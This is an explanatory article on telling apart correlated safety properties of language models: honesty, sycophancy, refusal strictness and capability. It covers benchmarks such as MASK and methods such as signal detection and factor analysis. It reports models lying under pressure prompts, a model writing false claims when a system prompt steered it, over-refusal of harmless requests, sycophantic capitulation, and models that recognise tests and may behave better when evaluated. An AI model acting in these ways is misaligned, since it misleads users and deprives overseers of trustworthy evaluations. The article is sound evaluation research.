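# Separating correlated safety properties in language models

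## What the properties are and why they vary together

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, for safety properties such as whether a model states what it believes, whether it flatters its users, and whether it helps with harmful requests. Models that score well on one of these tests tend to score well on the others, and models with more general knowledge and better reasoning often score higher too. Separating correlated safety properties means working out which property a test measured, which one a training method changed, and whether two of them are actually the same property.

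Suppose a company runs a tax-advice assistant on model A and replaces it with model B. Complaints about bad advice fall by a third. On published tests, B is more honest than A, refuses more harmful requests, flatters less and knows more. Any of these differences could explain the drop. B may know the tax code better. It may be less prone than A to telling customers they can claim deductions that it would rule out if asked neutrally. It may keep to a correct answer when a customer pushes back. Or it may decline the awkward questions, so that fewer customers get advice at all. The company can't tell from the four scores which explanation is right, and it needs to know before it picks the next model or decides what to train for.

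### The properties

Honesty is stating what one believes. A language model's belief is commonly defined by its behaviour, as the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty using this definition, and counts a model as dishonest when its statement contradicts its belief. For example, a model is dishonest if it answers "about 11%" to a plain question about the US poverty rate in 2020, then writes "below 5%" in a politician's press release.

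Truthfulness is agreement between a model's statements and the facts. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is untruthful, but it is still honest if it gives the same answer to every neutral question on the subject. *Truthful AI* (2021) expresses the relation in logic and adds a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are true. For every statement $S$, honest means $\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$, undeluded means $\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$, and truthful means $\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$. The first two conditions together imply the third, so an honest and undeluded system is truthful. The reverse does not hold, because a system can have a false belief and state the truth by contradicting it. A truthfulness score can therefore rise because a model lies less or because it knows more.

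Sources use these terms differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense above. It exempts performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay the user asked for, from its honesty rules and treats helping someone deceive a third party as a question of harm rather than honesty. MASK includes press statements and grant proposals that could plausibly deceive an outside audience. The same press release could therefore count as a lie under MASK but raise no question of honesty under Anthropic's rules.

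Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, give an example in which a model has criticised a startup's finances and the user then mentions experience with a startup accelerator. A sycophantic model withdraws the criticism, although it has learned nothing new about the finances. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found the term applied both to agreement with a user's claims and to flattery of the user as a person. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice.

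Refusal strictness is how readily a model declines requests, harmful or not. For example, a strict model won't explain how to get into a neighbour's email account, but a lax one will. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. In an example from *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), someone asks how to kill a person in the video game Call of Duty, and the model replies, "I cannot provide guidance on harmful or dangerous activities." The two properties are easy to confuse in a score, because a model that declined every request would score perfectly on harmful ones.

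Capability is what a model knows and can work out, such as the answer to a physics problem. A capability score summarises a model's results on many knowledge and reasoning tests in one number. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed one from twelve tests, weighting them so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and scores on many safety tests track it closely.

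### Where a model gets its properties

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour using examples of good answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists sycophancy and over-refusal among the tendencies that earlier research found to vary between models and to depend on post-training. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores on MASK largely to design decisions and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), rather than to scale alone.

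A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, so a single run can provide a series of models to compare. A model family is a group of models that share central parts of their training, such as data, base model or developer. Models in the same family resemble one another for reasons unrelated to how honesty relates to refusal, so ten models from two families are much weaker evidence about that relationship than ten unrelated models.

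### What can produce a correlation

Rank correlations, which are common in this field, run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, −1 means that they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means that there is no overall tendency either way. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Gemini models, reports rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 between sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, and concludes that failures cluster. It annotates some of the pairs with arrows, including one from sycophancy to compliance. But correlations have no direction, so the same figure could arise if compliance caused sycophancy, or if neither affected the other.

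When neither property causes the other, they may correlate because of a confounder, which is a common cause of both. A latent factor, by contrast, is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way several test scores vary together across models. Petrova and Burden ran 24 models through 904 scenarios and found one general factor across behaviours as different as honesty and acceptance of human oversight, with self-preservation as the notable exception. They interpret it as a sign that alignment is a single construct. They may be right, but the factor summarises the correlations without explaining them, and any of the explanations below could account for such a factor.

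**One property may cause the other.** A model with a strong tendency to please might help with a harmful request for the same reason that it praises a bad poem. If so, reducing sycophancy would increase refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this idea on three models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. In the largest model, their training technique left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same sycophantic examples, but refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2%. In the smallest model, refusal fell. These results are evidence against a strong causal link for plainly worded requests. A weaker link may exist when the user also presses the model to comply, because selected versions then recovered part of the refusal lost through sycophantic training.

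**Both follow from a common cause.** Scale is one candidate. Post-training effort is another, because a developer who spends heavily on post-training tends to work on several properties at once. Anthropic's constitution asks for honesty, critical engagement instead of "empty validation", and care about harm, and it also allows for correcting Claude where Claude is too conservative. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Such training could make a model more honest, less sycophantic and better at deciding when to refuse, without any of these changes affecting the others. Training that strengthened a shared persona behind all three properties could also improve them together.

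An invented example shows how large a correlation differences in post-training can create. Eight models receive either little post-training or a lot. A lot of post-training adds 20 points each to honesty and refusal. Each model's two scores also shift 5 points up or down, and the two shifts are unrelated to each other.

| Model | Post-training effort | Honesty | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
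| 1 | low | 45 | 55 |
| 2 | low | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | low | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | low | 55 | 65 |
| 5 | high | 65 | 75 |
| 6 | high | 65 | 85 |
| 7 | high | 75 | 75 |
| 8 | high | 75 | 85 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between honesty and refusal is 0.8 across all eight models, but exactly zero within the four low-effort models and within the four high-effort models. A method that adds 10 points of honesty would add no refusal. Someone who saw only the last two columns might expect it to add 8 points, because the line they would fit rises 0.8 points in refusal for each point of honesty. The effort column reveals the mistake here, but outsiders seldom have that information for real models.

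**The tests overlap.** Two tests may partly measure the same thing. Petrova and Burden count resistance to sycophancy as part of honesty, so a model that gives in to users automatically loses honesty points in their scoring. Tests can also share a format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used results for 53 models on 56 tests to examine why some tests rank models alike. In a regression on three concepts (reasoning, comprehension and refusal), a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Tests that use another language model to grade free-form answers mostly formed their own cluster. If an honesty test and a refusal test both use a grader that favours a certain tone, models with that tone will do well on both. A correlation of this sort should shrink when researchers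 change the grader or the format, but one that comes from a causal link between the properties should remain.

**They are one property under two names.** *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* describes this as an old problem in psychology, along with the reverse problem of using one name for several different things. Both can occur in AI testing. The split verdict on Gemini looks like a case of one name covering two behaviours, while sticking to a correct answer under pressure could be labelled honesty in one test and resistance to sycophancy in another. If two names refer to one property, nothing can change one without changing the other, so a single clean case in which only one changed is enough to show that they are different properties. Failing to find such a case is much weaker evidence that they are the same, since the tests or training methods may be too imprecise to separate them.

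These explanations can hold together, and in different proportions for different pairs of properties.

### Three senses of "separate"

Researchers can *measure* two properties separately when one can change without affecting the score for the other. MASK does this by comparing a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure knowledge, so a model that is wrong about the facts can still get a full score for honesty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes two relevant kinds of evidence from measurement theory. Convergent evidence concerns whether a score relates as expected to scores for similar concepts, and discriminant evidence concerns whether it relates as expected to scores for distinct ones.

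To estimate the effects of two properties separately, researchers need models in which the properties vary independently enough. Such models can be scarce even when each property is measured well. For example, refusal is tested with harmful requests and over-refusal with harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores. A researcher studying which of the two drives users away would therefore have a good measure of each, but few models that refuse often on one test and rarely on the other. This problem is called collinearity, in which explanatory variables correlate so strongly that nobody can estimate their separate effects precisely.

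Changing two properties separately requires an intervention that changes one and leaves the other as it was. This result is called a dissociation, or a double dissociation if a second intervention does the reverse. The intervention may be targeted fine-tuning, which is further training meant to change one named property, or it may act on the model's internal activations. Any other property that changes is a side effect. Wang and colleagues achieved a dissociation in one direction when they reduced sycophancy with hardly any change in direct refusal.

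Separating properties in one sense does not guarantee separating them in the next. The invented table is constructed so that honesty can change while refusal stays the same, but a researcher who had only models 1 and 8 could not estimate the separate effects of honesty and refusal on anything.

### What depends on the answer

A developer choosing a model for an AI agent may well compare candidates on one safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked whether one such score can substitute for another and found that three tests ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1. On R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of agents at work, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. The AgentHarm score they used is based on how much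 of a harmful task the agent completes and leaves out whether it refused, so a weak model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the task. These results don't make either test invalid for its own purpose. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues that validity depends on the claim a score has to support, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. The claim that an agent is safe is much broader than the claim that it completes few harmful tasks, so it needs stronger evidence.

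The choice of training method also depends on why the properties vary together. If sycophancy caused most harmful compliance, training against sycophancy would also make a model refuse more harmful requests, with no separate training. If the two merely share a cause, a developer has to work on each. If a method has made a model more likely to refuse requests in general, the model may refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can lead models to reject innocent prompts such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

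Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, so they extrapolate from the properties they have measured. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models towards each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these changes from a description of the experiment, without seeing any results, and its forecasts correlated with the measured changes at about 0.35. Predictions based on the results of the same fine-tuning on the other models correlated at 0.71. The side effects are regular enough to learn from experiment, but so far reasoning from the traits' names and definitions has captured only a modest part of the pattern.

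## Tests that keep one property from standing in for another

When a score has several possible explanations, test designers can add a second measurement that would come out differently under each one.

### Honesty and knowledge

MASK scores honesty separately from knowledge by comparing a model's statements with the model's own beliefs. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as one about the US poverty rate. Each example goes through four steps.

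1. The model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no one, the model also answers two related questions. Consistent answers count as its belief.
2. In a separate conversation, the model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. The request for a politician's press release, described earlier, is one example.
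3. A second language model, the judge, reads the responses and extracts the position each one takes on the proposition, if it takes one.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the truth to score accuracy.

The pressure prompts never offer new evidence, because a model told that "new evidence suggests X" might change its belief, and its new statement would then be sincere. The judge's task is narrow because Ren and colleagues found that a judge was unreliable when asked directly whether statement and belief matched. On 150 examples, the full procedure agreed with their hand labels 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in a quarter of cases from one that lies in half, but a gap of two or three percentage points between models means little.

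Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often under pressure. If the honesty score only measured knowledge, it too would have risen with compute.

### How abstaining raises an honesty score

The negative correlation needs some care, because of how MASK treats evasion. A model may dodge the question under pressure, or give inconsistent answers to the neutral questions and so have no belief to contradict. MASK records these cases separately but doesn't count them as lies. The honesty score is therefore

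$$1 - P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{honest}) + P(\text{evades or has no belief}).$$

Three of the models that Ren and colleagues tested show the effect. The first two columns of figures and the accuracy column are theirs, and the others are calculated from those. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score | Honest, out of honest and lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
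| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 | 78.6 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the honesty score by more than 13 points. But Llama stated what it believed in only 14% of cases, compared with 48% for Claude. When evasions and cases with no belief are excluded, Claude comes first.

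The same cases distort the relation between honesty and knowledge. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, explains that an example with no consistent belief counts as "not a lie" for honesty and as incorrect for accuracy. Such examples therefore raise the honesty score and lower the accuracy of a small model with few stable beliefs. Across all 32 models in the published results, the ordinary correlation between honesty score and accuracy is about −0.70. It is about −0.54 when honesty is instead measured as the share of honest answers among those that are either honest or lies. The scoring rule therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the negative relation.

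Ren and colleagues ran a similar check against computing power. The negative correlation between honesty and computing power weakened when they left out examples where the model held no belief. It disappeared when they also gave each model ten attempts and counted a single lie as a failure. It is safe to conclude that extra scale did not make these models more honest, but much less certain that it made them less honest.

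Newer models have scored far higher. Top scores on Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples, were about 96% by September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first, so a model's honesty score can change by ten points without new training. In the replication preview, which covers seven newer models, accuracy still rose with scale. Most of the seven fell on or below the old honesty trend, but two were much more honest than the trend predicted and were also among the most accurate, so high capability and high honesty can evidently go together.

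### Honesty, obedience and skill at deceiving

MASK's honesty score doesn't depend on how much a model knows, but it still depends on how willing the model is to follow instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower MASK score than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. The drop came from system prompts, the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it toward such claims. Its written reasoning described the claims as false and the request as "low-harm".

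In the same document, an automated audit found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models. The audit's measure of user deception covers deception that nobody asked for, while MASK also counts falsehoods written on request, so both results can be right. It would help to score separately the MASK prompts that explicitly ask for a statement against the model's beliefs, because a model that lied only on those prompts would have a problem with obedience more than with honesty. Scale AI estimates that such prompts make up 15–25% of most MASK categories and about half of the disinformation category.

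Skill at deceiving is another possible stand-in. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, who must deceive the other players, and found no statistically significant link. With only 12 models, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

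### Refusal strictness and recognition of harm

A model that refuses a harmful request may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse many requests, harmful or not. Testers can check which by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks like it. For example, they might pair "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" with "How do I get back into my own email account?". A model that reacts only to the topic will treat both alike. Harmless prompts about cake recipes would be a poor control, because any model can tell them from the harmful ones by vocabulary alone.

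Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes, turns the two refusal rates into two separate quantities. It assumes that every prompt gives the model some impression of harm. The impressions from harmless prompts vary around one average and those from harmful prompts vary around a higher one, both following a normal curve with the same spread. The model refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts it refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

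$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two averages, and it measures recognition of harm. The criterion $c$ measures the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a stricter model.

Here are two invented models:

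| | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 1.64 + 0.52 ≈ 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Model B | 80% | 7% | 0.84 + 1.48 ≈ 2.32 | 0.32 |

B distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than A does. It looks clearly less safe on harmful prompts alone, mostly because its refusal threshold is looser. With a threshold strict enough to refuse 95% of harmful prompts, as A does, B would refuse about 25% of harmless ones, compared with A's 30%.

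B is still not the safer model as it stands, because it answers four times as many harmful requests as A. A developer can use $d'$ to choose which remedy to try. B needs a stricter threshold, since it has no special trouble recognising harm. The difference in $d'$ (0.15) is also too small to trust without a lot of data. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.24 with 200 prompts of each kind. It would take roughly 2,200 prompts of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors.

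The equal-spread assumption also matters, and testers can't check it with only one pair of refusal rates. They can collect more pairs by running the same language model under stricter and looser system prompts. If $d'$ stays about the same while $c$ changes, the data are consistent with the assumption.

Anthropic reports results for harmful and benign requests separately, which is the minimum this analysis needs. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A looser refusal threshold would produce both results, but someone who saw only the low over-refusal rate might have credited the model with better judgement. The model also handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, so at least part of its behaviour can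 change without retraining.

### Sycophancy and ignorance

When a model agrees with a user's false statement, it may be giving in to the user, or it may hold the same mistaken belief. To distinguish the two, testers use a method similar to the first step of MASK. They ask each question neutrally, then ask it again with the user's wrong answer attached, and count only the cases where the model's answer changes.

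Suppose users assert a wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and two models each agree with 30 of them. When asked neutrally, the first model gave the same wrong answer to 20 questions, so it gave in on 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. The second gave only 2 of the wrong answers when asked neutrally, so it gave in on 28 of the other 98, or 29%. The second model is more than twice as sycophantic, even though the raw agreement rates are identical.

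Filtering gives each model a different set of questions. A knowledgeable model is left with harder ones, and it may be less sure of its answers to them. Restricting the test to questions that every model gets right would make the comparison fairer, but would leave only a smaller set of easy questions.

### Sycophancy and justified updating

Changing an answer after a user objects is sometimes the right thing to do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a model should move. Take a yes-or-no question. The model gives its first answer a probability $p$ of being right, and users of this kind are right with probability $q$. If the user has reached a view independently and disagrees, the model's new probability $p'$ should satisfy

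$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model that is 90% confident in its answer, the model should drop to about 79% and keep the answer. A model that starts at 60% should drop to about 39% and switch. A test that counts every switch as sycophancy would penalise the second model for reasoning well. It would also miss a model that fell from 90% to 55%, because that model kept its answer despite giving the objection far too much weight.

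Setting $q$ is the hard part in practice, because testers have to decide how reliable the imagined user is and make that clear in the prompt. A bare "Are you sure?" avoids most of this difficulty because it contains almost no evidence. A model that systematically abandons its answers in response is probably reacting to social pressure.

A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on resistance to pressure, so testers also need to pair bad objections with cases in which the user is right. A less sycophantic model can also become too negative in tone. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A sycophancy score alone would not have shown this increase.

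### Sycophancy and politeness

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for separating sycophancy from ordinary good manners. A response is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has given a cue, such as an opinion or a claim to expertise; the response moves towards that cue; and the move makes the response a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise uncorrected. The rule allows comforting someone after a bad exam, but not telling them without evidence that the marking was unfair. It also allows changing an answer because of a good argument. This definition is not yet an established test, since the only trial so far is a pilot in which annotators labelled 48 items.

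Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire for conversations that have no correct answer, such as those about relationships. They began with 30 statements and used three samples totalling 877 people to cut them down to eight. Raters read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and say how far they agree with each statement. The statements form three groups:

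- uncritical agreement, as in "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user
- obsequiousness, as in "Showed excessive flattery"
- excitement, as in "Was enthusiastic about the conversation".

The three groups correlated with one another at 0.27 to 0.62, so they are related but far from interchangeable, and a single total can hide which one a model scores high on. Chatbots told to be sycophantic scored higher on all three than chatbots told to challenge the user.

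The scale is less good at separating sycophancy from politeness. Sycophancy ratings were consistently linked with ratings of empathy. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. The wording of the statements could also explain the link, because a chatbot that is sincerely enthusiastic about a good idea, and agrees with it for good reasons, would score high on two of the three groups. The scale measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to readers, so a separate check is needed to tell whether its agreement was warranted, such as the third condition of Li and colleagues.

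### One judge for several properties

Suppose the AI judge mentioned earlier, which gives higher scores to answers in a certain tone, grades both an honesty test and a refusal test. If this bias accounts for a fifth of the variance between models on each test, and nothing else connects the two scores, they will correlate at 0.2.

Direct evidence on the size of such biases is patchy. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it either that Claude had produced them or that another developer's model had. It was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told the transcripts were Claude's. A bias that small would hardly matter when models' scores differ by several points, but it could change the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores.

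A simple check is to rescore the responses with a different judge. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) graded responses for sycophancy with both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. The judges' agreement on which type of sycophancy each response showed was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it unlikely that the scores came from one developer's quirks, but it can't rule out a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for cautious wording. Comparing the judges with human raters can help detect a shared bias, and giving the judge less to decide can reduce it. MASK's judge only has to report what the response claimed, so a pleasant tone has little chance to affect the result.

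Shared answer keys can have the same effect as shared judges. Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* and found that labelling errors in older datasets reappear unchanged in newer ones built from them. Two tests built from the same dataset may therefore agree partly because they repeat its mistakes. Land and Bikel also removed 8% of the questions from their analysis because every generative model gave the same answer, so these questions don't reveal differences between models. A large share of them were safety questions.

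### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would score better on honesty, sycophancy and refusal at once. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. If so, every safety score would correlate with capability, even if more capable models were no safer in real use.

Anthropic left some results out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The missing material was the full results for scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the tests it didn't comment on, since the scenarios were all variants of only three stories.

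Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Recognition also doesn't explain every change in a score. Mythos 5.1's outputs mentioned possibly being tested about as often as those of earlier models, yet its MASK score fell.

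Rewriting the same scenario to be more realistic gives a cleaner comparison than sorting conversations by whether the model voiced suspicion, because far-fetched scenarios may provoke both suspicion and unusual behaviour. MASK takes a similar precaution by avoiding prompts with placeholder names such as "ABC Company" or "John Doe", which suggest that nobody will use the output. If several safety scores drop together when the scenarios become more realistic, the model's recognition that it was being tested was probably raising them all.

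### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a general check for shared-method problems in 1959. In their multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure every property (trait) with every method and compare the correlations. The invented matrix below covers honesty and refusal of harmful requests across a set of models. One method uses multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, and the other uses free-form responses graded by an AI judge.

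| | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, AI judge | Refusal, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty, multiple choice** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Refusal, multiple choice** | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| **Honesty, AI judge** | **0.60** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| **Refusal, AI judge** | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.50 | (0.87) |

The figures in brackets show how well each test agrees with itself when repeated, and they should be the highest in the matrix. The bold figures show how well two methods of measuring the same property agree. They are reasonably high, at 0.60 and 0.55, which is evidence that both methods measure the property they are meant to.

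The remaining four figures are correlations between honesty and refusal. They are 0.15 and 0.10 when the methods differ, 0.35 when both tests are multiple choice, and 0.50 when the AI judge grades both. A researcher who had used only the AI judge would have reported a correlation of 0.50, most of which would have come from the judge.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that applies the matrix, lists the usual criteria. The strictest requires each bold figure to exceed every correlation between different properties measured by the same method. This matrix passes narrowly, with 0.55 against 0.50.

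Researchers have begun to use the matrix on language models, mostly for personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires. It accepted a trait as distinct if the correlation between its scores on the two questionnaires exceeded their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. That margin is demanding, but the two methods are similar, so a model's habits in answering questionnaires could affect both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also compared two questionnaires in a matrix, then checked the models' self-descriptions against ratings of their responses. No AI judge rated models from its own provider. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods, so that a model that understands an idiom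 in English but not in Bengali would show up as inconsistent.

The closest attempt for safety tests is the study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues. Existing benchmarks don't cover every property with every method, so the team couldn't fill in a complete matrix. They asked instead whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Some of the tests may be poor, or their designers may have used the same label for different things. One bias measure, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

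## What scores from many models show

Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by concept and then checked whether the scores fitted the labels. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 started from the scores instead. Researchers tested many models, found which scores rose and fell together, and then decided what each group of tests had in common. Their results were quite different. In one study, a single factor accounted for most of the differences between models, while in another the tests shared only a weak signal.

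### Principal components and factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. Researchers put the columns on the same scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

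Studies usually report the share of the total variance that the first component explains. The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate, but also on how many tests there are. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component explains

$$r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

of the variance. Two unrelated tests therefore give a first component of 50%, and ten unrelated tests give one of 10%. A small number of models pushes the share up further, because some tests will line up by accident. To allow for this, researchers run a parallel analysis: they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

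Factor analysis adds an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, a model's standardised score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + u_i,$$

where $f$ is the model's position on the latent factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading and $u_i$ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, tests $i$ and $j$ must correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, should correlate at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If the second and third actually correlate at 0.75, one factor isn't enough and the researcher adds another. The factors may also correlate with each other.

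Neither method supplies names, so a researcher looks at the tests with the highest loadings and picks a label such as "truthfulness", which may not fit.

### Item response theory

Component and factor analyses usually take one total per test. Item response theory works with the individual prompts (items) and allows for the fact that some are harder or more informative than others. The two-parameter version gives the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ as

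$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and −1, and two items have difficulty 0. On an item with discrimination 2, the models pass 88% and 12% of the time. On an item with discrimination 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so this item is much less useful for telling the models apart.

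Item response theory comes from exams for people, where $\theta$ is an ability. On a safety test, $\theta$ is whatever tendency raises the score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls this "latent safety ability" but describes it as a summary of behaviour that doesn't depend on an answer key.

Fitting the formula takes a lot of data, and there are far fewer language models than exam candidates. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models in half and fitted the formula to each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. After they added assumptions that rule out extreme values, the items kept 76%.

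Researchers can also describe each language model with several ability scores and use the data to choose how many. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a way to do this for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The method is to hide a fifth of the responses, fit statistical models with one or more abilities to the rest, and see which best predicts the hidden responses. If an extra ability improves the predictions, researchers still have to work out what it represents.

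### The capability component

The capability score in *Safetywashing* is the first component of its twelve knowledge and reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues turned every safety test so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with this score. These are some of the results:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
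| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows few stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
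| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

The capability score explains about 71% of the variance in its twelve tests, so a typical test has a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71) with the score. MT-Bench's correlation is nearly as high, at 0.787. A developer could train a larger model to raise its MT-Bench score, then report the gain as progress on alignment.

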